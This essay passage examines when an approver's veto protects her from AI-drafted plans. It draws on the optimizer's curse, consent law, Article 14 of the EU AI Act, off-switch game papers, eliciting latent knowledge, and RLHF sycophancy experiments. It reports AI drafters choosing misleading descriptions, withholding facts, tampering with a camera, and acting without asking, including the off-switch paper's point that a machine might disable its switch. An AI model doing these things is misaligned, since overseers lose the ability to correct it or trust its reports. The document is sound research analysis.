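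She can still allow for surprises. If earlier moves cost the firm 2 more on average than their plans had listed, she can take 2 off the value of every plan. This can make her valuations right on average again, even if she doesn't know what the surprise will be. But 2 is too little for the plan that silently drops the consents, which she would value at +3.9 when it is really worth −0.1.

Setting the allowance also requires a record of past moves, and that record will miss costs that nobody noticed. When a firm starts using an AI drafter, its record of moves planned by its own engineers may be a poor guide to what the AI's plans leave out.

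### Plans that reach the approver because they look good

Correct starting beliefs do not help an approver who fails to use them. Suppose refusing a plan is worth 0 and the informed values of the plans she receives follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so most are worse than refusing. She judges each plan at its informed value plus an error. The errors are independent of the plans' values and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so on average she neither overrates nor underrates plans.

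Half of the variation in her judgements comes from real differences between plans and half from error. If she judges a plan at s, only half of the distance between s and the average plan is therefore real, and the plan is worth

−1 + ½(s + 1) = (s − 1)/2

on average. A plan she judges at +0.5 is worth −0.25. Plans break even at a judged value of 1.

If she approves everything she judges above 0, she approves about 24% of the plans. She judges two thirds of those to be worth less than 1, and they lose value on average. The plans she approves look worth +0.83 on average but are actually worth −0.08. With a cutoff of 1, she would approve about 8% of the plans and gain an average of 0.32 on each. The proof still stands, because it assumes an approver who weighs her impression against how rare good plans are. If the average plan were worth +1, the break-even point would be −1, and such an approver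 should approve even some plans that look slightly worse than refusing.

These plans reached her at random, but a drafter can choose which plan to submit. Suppose it writes 100 plans, all worth −0.5, and can predict how she will rate each one, as an AI system trained to win approval might learn to do. It submits the one she will rate highest. The largest of her 100 rating errors is about 2.5 on average, so she rates that plan at about +2, even though every statement in it may be true.

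This plan passes the cutoff of 1, and the formula (s − 1)/2 values it at +0.5. The formula assumes that plans differ in value as much as her errors vary, but these plans all have the same value, so the correct discount would bring the estimate back to −0.5.

Searching through many plans can find a better one. If the 100 plans had varied in value like the ones she normally receives, the best-looking one would have seemed worth about +2.5 and been worth about +0.8, because the search would have favored plans that were better as well as plans she overrated. But when a drafter writes 100 descriptions of the same plan, choosing the best-looking description only makes her overrate it. In both cases, the approver sees one finished plan.

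Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to disappoint, even if the estimates have no bias, because that estimate is probably the highest partly because of error. In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85.

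Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) fixed an error in their simulation. It raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when true values are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart.

### What the approver must know to discount

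Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand, and then to choose by the corrected figures. They call this "disciplined skepticism". Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, presents it as mixing a noisy estimate with a prior one. For an approver, a plan judged at s is worth

μ + w(s − μ),

where μ is the average value of plans of that kind. The weight w is the variance of their true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her errors. The formula (s − 1)/2 is the case where μ is −1 and w is ½.

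She therefore has to know how good such plans usually are, how much they differ, and how large her own errors tend to be. A mistake about any of these can reverse her decision. If her errors had a variance of 3 instead of 1, w would be ¼, and a plan judged at +2 would be worth −0.25 instead of +0.5. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post working through Smith and Winkler's argument, likewise notes that the remedy loses its guarantee if the assumed starting distribution differs from the true one.

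The post also mentions a workaround, a hierarchical model that estimates the starting distribution from the options themselves, but the approver would need to see those options. If the drafter showed the head of operations all 100 plans, her judgements would scatter around −0.5 with a variance of about 1. If she knew that her errors alone produce a variance of 1, she could conclude that the plans hardly differ in value and that the best-looking one is worth about −0.5, like the rest. Under approval-only oversight she sees only the plan that looks worth +2, and may not know that the other 99 exist.

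## Two meanings of "by the approver's own lights"

An approver who accepts a plan that looks worth +2 but is really worth −0.5 might still say that she chose well by her own lights. She is right if she means her beliefs, because accepting looked better to her than refusing. But if she means her values, she is wrong, because refusing would have given her more of what she cares about.

The veto guarantees that the approver does well by her own beliefs, but only in a trivial sense. If the head of operations approves the move because she puts the risk of losing the customer records at 1% instead of 5%, her decision is reasonable given that belief, and it would be just as reasonable if the assistant had made up the 1% figure. The guarantee holds even if the drafter lies to her about everything.

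Judging the choice by her values means applying what she wants to the facts. She counts it as a gain of 10 if the records survive and a loss of 400 if they do not, so her values favour refusal at a 5% risk of losing them. The veto could therefore have protected her only if she had understood the risk better.

The second sense seems to be the one that matters, because the approver wants to keep the records, and reasonably believing that she will keep them is not enough. But someone has to establish the facts and her values, and that person may not be the approver. Several economists have considered this a good reason to rely on what people actually agree to.

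### Agreement as the test of improvement

James Buchanan made the best-known case for this view in *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959). Boettke (2013) writes in *Peter Boettke’s second comment on Brennan et al* that Buchanan wanted economists to offer their reforms as hypotheses and test them by seeking agreement, with a reform failing the test if it did not win agreement.

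*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), sets out the premise that only the individual can measure his own satisfaction. If that is so, no expert can declare that a change has made someone better off. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018) reproduces a 1982 passage in which Buchanan defines efficiency as whatever tends to emerge from voluntary agreement. To avoid this definition, he thought, one must either assume that outsiders know people's subjective valuations or drop individual valuations altogether.

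His argument is convincing about half of the records calculation. Only the head of operations can say how bad it would be to lose her oldest customers' records, and an engineer who told her that −400 was too negative would be replacing her priorities with his own. But the engineer may well know better than she does how often exports from the old system fail. Informed value uses her −400 and his 5%, so calculating it doesn't require anyone to read her mind.

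However, an auditor cannot infer either number from her approval alone. Suppose he knows that the risk is 5%, sees her approve, and assumes that she knew the risk too. At 5%, the move breaks even if she puts the loss of the records at 190, since 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. He would conclude that she puts it below 190, when she puts it at 400. To learn her values, he would have to ask her.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, people who agree to a decision must each "expect" to be better off, or at least no worse off. Their agreement is therefore evidence of the decision's value as they judge it. Buchanan's comparison with hypotheses also supports a modest reading of what agreement shows, because a hypothesis that survives one test, run by one person with limited information, can still be false.

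### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme and lets them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They call whoever arranges the options a choice architect. An AI drafter is a powerful choice architect because it both selects the plan and writes the description.

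The economist Robert Sugden argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. The first covers people who already want to choose differently but lack the self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit. Sugden finds this reading coherent but doubts that it covers many cases. The second appeals to what people would prefer if they had full information and made no errors. It covers far more cases, but somebody has to work out what those error-free preferences are, so people are no longer judging for themselves.

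Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler never tried to avoid the charge of paternalism and meant the standard to limit what a paternalist may do. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. His other example is Luke, who has heart disease, forgets his medicine, and is glad when his doctor sends text reminders.

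Thomas, another of Sunstein's examples, is a harder case. He is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, he has the operation and is content. If his doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses and is equally content. Sunstein concedes that his standard does not favor either outcome, and that somebody has to look directly at Thomas's welfare or at what informed people typically choose. He thinks the standard still helps because it rules out outcomes that people dislike after experiencing them.

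Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that Thomas might agree to the operation, then read a website shortly before surgery that stresses the opposite risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement changes with the description, it cannot determine which description he should have had. Sugden also sees no psychological basis for the idea that people have a hidden, error-free set of preferences beneath their actual choices.

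This objection has less force in the records case. The head of operations wants the records to survive however anyone describes the move, so telling her that the risk is 5% requires no theory of her hidden preferences. Sugden accepts that it is unproblematic to give people information they need to act on stable preferences.

His objection does apply if her values depend on the wording. Suppose she puts the loss at 400 when the plan opens with the saving, and at 1,200 when it opens with the story of a firm that lost everything. If the risk really were 1%, the move would be worth +5.9 to her after the first opening and 9.9 − 12 = −2.1 after the second. She has all the facts both times, so no further fact can decide between the two answers. At the true risk of 5%, the move is worth −10.5 or −50.5, so she should refuse either way. Informed value therefore settles the choice when all fair descriptions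 lead to the same one, but when they lead to different choices, the drafter's wording may decide the matter.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

A firm might try to make approval more reliable by asking for a second signature, but whether that helps depends on why each person signed. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) gave the name "spurious unanimity" to cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

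Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and sweep away a backward way of life. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge for the small convenience they expect from it, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone is in favour, but at least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do. Mongin concludes that an international organisation should not use this unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge.

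Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each should fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. But their true chances of winning must add up to 100%, so at least one man's chance is below 5/6, and he would be better off staying at home. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they do not claim that it should not take place.

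In the records case, the head of operations might sign because she expects every old record to arrive in the new system, while the marketing director might sign because he expects the move to drop the old records, which he finds a nuisance. One of them has misread the plan. Anyone who asked for their reasons would find this out, but the signed form would not show it.

Some economists would therefore give agreement less weight when beliefs conflict. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot, and they count an agreement as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. This test rules out the duel, but not an agreement based on a shared mistake. If both managers put the risk of losing the records at 1%, one set of beliefs justifies both signatures, yet the plan is still worth −10.5.

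Even honest and competent reviewers can mislead someone who only counts their votes. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even. Anyone who drew a white ball will assume it was the only one and answer no. If both answer no, both must have drawn white, so the number is two and the correct answer is yes.

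Two reviewers of the database move could be in the same position. One knows that exports sometimes fail partway, and the other knows that the old supplier deletes closed accounts within a day. Each fact looks tolerable alone, so both reviewers approve, but the two facts together make the plan reckless. In Mongin's example, the error disappears once the two people hear each other's answers. Reviewers of a plan would do even better to share what they know.

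### Informed consent in medicine

A patient who signs a consent form approves a plan that someone else drafted, and courts have spent decades deciding how much weight to give the signature. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a pregnant woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician had not told her that women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician left this out because she thought that serious harm to the baby was unlikely and that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the delay in delivering him left him severely disabled.

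The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges added that doctors do not meet this duty by overwhelming patients with technical information or by routinely collecting signatures.

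A signature given without adequate disclosure still has some force. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), an English judge held that a patient who understands in broad terms what an operation involves has given real consent, so the surgeon has not committed battery. That consent does not excuse the surgeon for failing to warn of a risk, and the patient can still sue for negligence.

The law here requires more than judged value but less than informed value. A doctor must respect a fully informed patient's choice even if it is a bad one, and has no duty to disclose risks that no reasonable doctor would have known about. For the head of operations, a similar rule would cover the missing marketing consents if the assistant knew about them or should have checked. It would not cover a fault that no competent drafter could have found, and she would bear that loss herself.

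### What approval establishes besides welfare

Approval can matter even when it is weak evidence of who gains. Until the head of operations approves the plan, the assistant is not entitled to close the firm's account, even if closing it would save a lot of money. Her approval gives the assistant permission, and people can permit things that are bad for them.

Mongin separates what people decide from what they prefer, and what they prefer from what is good for them. He prefers to go on smoking, for example, although stopping would be better for him on the whole. Voters may, for tactical reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least, and the election is still legitimate. Similarly, the head of operations might approve the move only because her chief executive wants it. Her approval would authorise the plan without showing that she thought it was better than refusing.

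Her permission covers what she understood she was permitting. She agreed to move the records, and the plan gave her no reason to think she was also agreeing to discard the customers' marketing consents. An assistant that found this problem halfway through the work could not treat her approval as permission to continue.

Approval also affects who answers for the result. If she approved a plan that clearly stated a 5% risk and the records vanished, her firm could reasonably ask why she took the chance. If the plan left the risk out, she might still have to explain why she asked no questions, but much of the blame would belong to whoever built or deployed the drafter. If a firm treats every signature as transferring all responsibility to the approver, the people who build or deploy its drafters have little reason to make them disclose risks.

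Finally, if she read the plan and followed her own judgement, her approval shows that she saw no decisive objection. She would have refused a plan that raised the yearly fee or left her staff without a database for a week, so a plan she approved probably does neither. How much else her approval rules out depends on which faults she could have recognised.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires more for oversight than the power to refuse. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to reject a system's output or stop the system, but also to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

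Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not change much, because even if the head of operations knows that people trust AI plans too readily, she still does not know which line of this plan to distrust. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce in court, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

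When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks suit this task because a second person who hasn't heard the first one's answer is more likely to catch a mistake. Separate checks suit the database move less well, because its two reviewers needed to combine what they knew.

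Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, often those of people other than the overseer. Under Buchanan's test, the customers would count only if they were in the group that has to agree. But under Article 14, an overseer could be fully satisfied with a decision and still have failed the people it affected.

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed its high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others. They also find that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and an assistant that moves a firm's customer records probably would not be.

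Where Article 14 does apply, it puts most of the burden on the provider. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the organisation has no clear duty to carry out the provider's oversight measures. They also call it naive to assume that overseers can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions.

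### Who corrects the approver

If the approver's own judgement does not settle whether a plan is good for her, an official, an expert or an AI system could override her decisions while claiming to serve her real preferences. Buchanan and Sugden both had reason to worry about this.

Informing her is much less intrusive than overruling her. If an engineer tells the head of operations that the risk is 5% and she believes him, the judged value of the move drops to −10.5 and she refuses it herself. Her judgement then agrees with her informed interests. The engineer influences her by choosing which facts to mention and how to put them, but she can ask someone else or decline to listen. Under the *Montgomery* judgment, patients may also choose not to hear about the risks.

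Overruling her requires much more confidence, because someone who blocks a plan she has approved must know the facts better than she does and also know how she weighs them. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends that regulators begin with a working presumption in favour of people's own choices. Where a mistake could be disastrous, a firm might still reasonably require an engineer's agreement as well as hers. The engineer might veto some good plans, but that veto, like hers, can only bring about the reversion outcome.

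Overruling a refusal is far more dangerous. If the head of operations turns down a good move because she overestimates the risk, the assistant would serve her values better by going ahead anyway. But if it could act whenever it concluded that she would agree with full understanding, she would no longer have a veto. Informed value is a sound standard for judging approvals and for deciding what an approver should hear beforehand, but it does not justify acting on a plan that she has refused.

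## AI theory: the off-switch game and what a fallible human adds

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine built to serve a person's interests would accept her veto and let her stop it. The paper addresses the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

In the game, the machine has one possible action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each value U might take. The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the machine off. The payoff is U if the action goes ahead and 0 if the machine is switched off. Waiting amounts to submitting a plan for approval, and 0 is the value of the reversion outcome.

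If she chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Averaged over the machine's uncertainty, the three options are worth

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so waiting has an average payoff at least as high as either of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker on average, because the human's choice reveals whether U is positive.

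This version of the veto guarantee assumes that the approver knows U from the start. Her judged value and her informed value are therefore equal, and the proof does not have to show that she would recognise a bad plan.

### What errors of judgement cost

Suppose U is +10 or −40 with equal chance. Acting without asking is worth −15 on average, and always refusing is worth 0. An approver who judges perfectly approves the good plans and refuses the bad ones, so her veto is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5.

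Now suppose she errs 30% of the time in each direction. Her veto is worth

0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 3.5 − 6 = −2.5.

The approver is right about seven plans in ten, but she would do better to refuse every plan unread. With an error rate of e, her veto is worth 5(1 − e) − 20e = 5 − 25e, so she breaks even at 20%. At her error rate of 30%, the veto is worth −2.5, while refusing everything is worth 0.

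Approving a bad plan does more harm here than refusing a good one. An approver who refuses half of the good plans but approves only 5% of the bad ones gets 2.5 − 1 = +1.5, although she makes more mistakes in total than one who misjudges 20% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones.

If she knew that she erred 30% of the time, she could allow for it. A plan that looked good to her would have a 70% chance of being good, so its expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, and she would refuse it and be back at 0. A machine that shared her interests and knew her error rate would switch itself off instead of sending her the plan.

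Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take up human error with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is fairly clear what the car ought to do and the child cannot judge its driving. For less extreme cases they use a human who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and β measures how unreliable she is. With β at 10, she approves the +10 plan 73% of the time and the −40 plan less than 2% of the time, so her veto is worth about +3.3.

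She does well because the formula makes large mistakes rare. That suits an approver who can see everything in a plan but is sometimes careless, and it poorly suits cases where consequences are hidden. If the head of operations does not know that moving the customer records will drop the marketing consents, she is just as likely to approve the move when the consents are worth 100 as when they are worth 6.

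For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper works out how much waiting gains over the better of the other two options:

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the machine's best guess).

The slope is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the plan gets better. If she approves half of all plans at random, the slope is 0 and asking her only does harm. A machine that expects +4 from acting would expect only +2 from asking.

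So a machine that is confident in its plan and doubts her judgement does best, by its own estimate, to act without asking. A machine that is certain of U has reason to wait only for a human who never errs. Acting without asking is right in the toddler's case, but dangerous if the machine's confidence is misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tell designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use. They also point out that, in their model, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, a machine might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

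Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the formula for human noise. Their human simply chooses wrongly with some probability, which may differ between good plans and bad ones. The value of waiting then depends on five numbers: the chance p that the plan is good, the average value g of good plans, the average value b of bad ones (which is negative), and the chances r and q that she judges good and bad plans correctly. Waiting is worth

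p × r × g + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × b.

With p at 0.5, r and q at 0.7, g at 10 and b at −40, this gives the same −2.5.

The formula holds only if she is as likely to miss a disastrous plan as one with a small loss, so they are wrong to present these numbers as enough for any pattern of beliefs and errors. Suppose half of the bad plans are worth −10 and half −70, which still averages −40, and she misses 30% of the bad plans overall. Her veto is worth +2 if all the plans she misses are −10 plans and −7 if they are all −70 plans, so we can't tell from an error rate alone whether a veto protects anyone.

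"A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game" treats a human who makes mistakes as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her, because the two behave identically.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In both of these models, the human can in principle know everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the machine each have only part of the facts. They receive the same payoff, so the machine has no aims of its own and no reason to mislead her. She is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking her, so any failure in this game happens without bad intent or carelessness.

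Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal chance, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal chance, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

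| Her system | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete anything.

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2. Since the four cases are equally likely, her veto is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. An approver with correct probabilities never does worse on average than by refusing everything, and here she does better. But half of her approvals are for legacy code that leaves her worse off than refusing, and she turns down legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have gained her 3.

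The pair do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she refuses it on 1.0 and approves it on 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant that serves her perfectly therefore gives her no chance to veto half the time, including in one case where she would have refused with full information.

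If the assistant could tell her in a plain sentence which code it had, the result would be better still, because she would approve exactly the two good cases and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always ask the human without any loss. This is the paper's most encouraging result for approval-only oversight, but the condition is demanding. An agent that has read an entire software project and then writes a one-page plan falls well short of it.

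Partial improvements have stranger effects. The paper proves that giving either side more information, or more possible messages, never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach together. It can nevertheless make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
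| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time. She refuses on both versions that start with 1 and approves on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3.

If a firm forbade the assistant to act without asking, better information would still raise the approver's average payoff from 1 to 7/6. But she would now approve code on version 1.1, where it is worth +0.5 on average, and sometimes that code would be type A, which gives her a payoff of −2. With less information she refused in that case, and none of her approvals turned out worse than refusing.

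Other examples in the paper have counterintuitive results. An assistant that knows less may ask less. Allowing an assistant one extra message can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

This assumes that she draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores that clue, and they consider her more realistic, citing experiments on how people play games. She can end up worse off for knowing more. Suppose code A is worth +6, +2 and +3 on the three versions, and code B is worth −5, −5 and +3. The assistant runs A without asking and asks only about B. If she knows only that her version starts with 1, she averages the four values for versions 1.0 and 1.1, gets −0.5, and refuses, which is right for B. If she knows that she has version 1.0, she averages +6 and −5, gets +0.5, and approves B, which crashes her system. The assistant's best reply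 is then to stop offering B, and the average payoff falls from about 2.3 to about 1.8. So an assistant that shares her goal completely can have a reason to keep facts from her.

These are small games built to prove that such effects are possible, and they don't show how often the effects occur in practice.

### Pictures of a diamond

An approver who can't see what is wrong with a plan might ask the AI system about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why the system's answers may not help.

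In one thought experiment, a vault called the SmartVault protects a diamond with more machinery than its owner knows how to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, and the system searches for action sequences whose pictures they would like. The owner is like an approver who cannot follow a plan and judges it by a preview.

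Some plans leave the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the pictures look the same. Because the system searches for plans whose pictures people like, it may come across the misleading ones without any intention to deceive, much as a drafter that picks the best-looking of 100 descriptions ends up with one that makes the plan look better than it is.

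To predict what a tampered camera will show, however, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They ask how to train a second component, the reporter, to use it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. Two different reporters would score perfectly on the easy cases. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the pictures and reports that. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly, so training doesn't favor one over the other. But when the pictures fool people into thinking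 the diamond is safe, the simulator reports that it is.

If the training data contains human mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator, because it reproduces the mistakes while the translator is marked down for correct answers. If there are no mistakes, the two score equally. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would then produce, but they reject any training strategy for which they can describe one plausible failure.

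They also tried to improve the data. One person could secretly tamper with the vault and label the result, since she knows about tricks that an observer would miss. That catches a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world before they label anything. People could then label more cases correctly, but there would still be a limit, because training a model to exploit a fact may be much easier than getting people to understand it. Finally, people could adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they could use it to label only the pictures.

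Even the direct translator may not be enough. The forum post *Is ELK enough?* argues that a plan can contain everything needed to locate the diamond while a faithful translation of the predictor still gives the diamond's location as the vault. A predictor only has to get the pictures right, so it may not track the diamond once the pictures no longer depend on where it is.

### Progress since 2021

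Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on this problem by the end of 2022, but the clearest recent theoretical result is negative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. For a capable enough system with enough information, the truthful answer and the honest answer are the same, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

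They then prove two theorems about an evaluator who marks answers by her own best guess. If her mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that does as well as possible in all circumstances will report her opinion instead of its own. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a system that reports her opinion. Their example is a system that learns from an engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. "Is it correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers throughout training, but different answers when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

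The second theorem states only a possibility, and it covers only training that does not favour any one system among systems that perform equally well. Real training might favour honest ones. Developers might also find a way to read a model's internal workings and use that as feedback. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a research direction but offer no solution. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the missing "diamond" problem.

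In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, then telling it afterwards that the evaluator is ideal. In one experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Calling a wrong answer wrong earned 1 point. Calling it right earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which a label in the prompt showed. When the researchers set the label to 0%, lower than anything in training, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

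That is an average over nine training runs, and in three of them the model kept its habit of agreeing. A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels and 82.0% for the original model, which had never seen the slanted answers. Harris and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

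The labels were accurate because the researchers had set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves. Training an assistant this way for the head of operations would require knowing how easily reviewers like her accept plans that lose records, including plans whose losses no reviewer ever noticed.

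## Experiments with AI trained to please the person who decides

Developers train most AI assistants partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs. Developers usually train a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then adjust the first so that its outputs get higher scores from the second.

Training an AI on raters' approval rewards good plans if the raters know what a plan will bring about. Otherwise it rewards plans that look good, and the optimizer's curse operates on a large scale because training searches a huge number of drafts for the ones raters like. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how an assistant trained this way affects people who are free to ignore its advice.

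### A shop where customers can decline

In the main task, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products of the same kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all of this information, although some features are listed only as "not specified". The customer can't see the features. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. She then buys one of the three or nothing.

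A customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails her requirement. If the product meets it, her score is the price of the cheapest product that would have met it, divided by the price she paid. In one scenario, two televisions that could play 3D films cost $1,807 and $1,475. A customer who needed that feature would score 1 for buying the cheaper one and 1,475/1,807 = 0.82 for buying the other.

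The chatbot is the drafter here, and buying nothing is the reversion outcome. With three products, the customer has a little more choice than an approver who sees a single plan, and she can guarantee herself a score of 0 by declining.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. For both, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who had talked to two shops' chatbots, and judged which shop had served it better. In ordinary RLHF, it based this judgment on the conversations alone. In the new method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement.

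They then recruited 200 people online. Half used a version of Meta's small model Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used a version trained on simulated outcomes. Each participant faced one of ten scenarios. They could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and they rated the service from 1 to 5 afterwards. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used this choice to measure regret.

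| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility (buying nothing = 0) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

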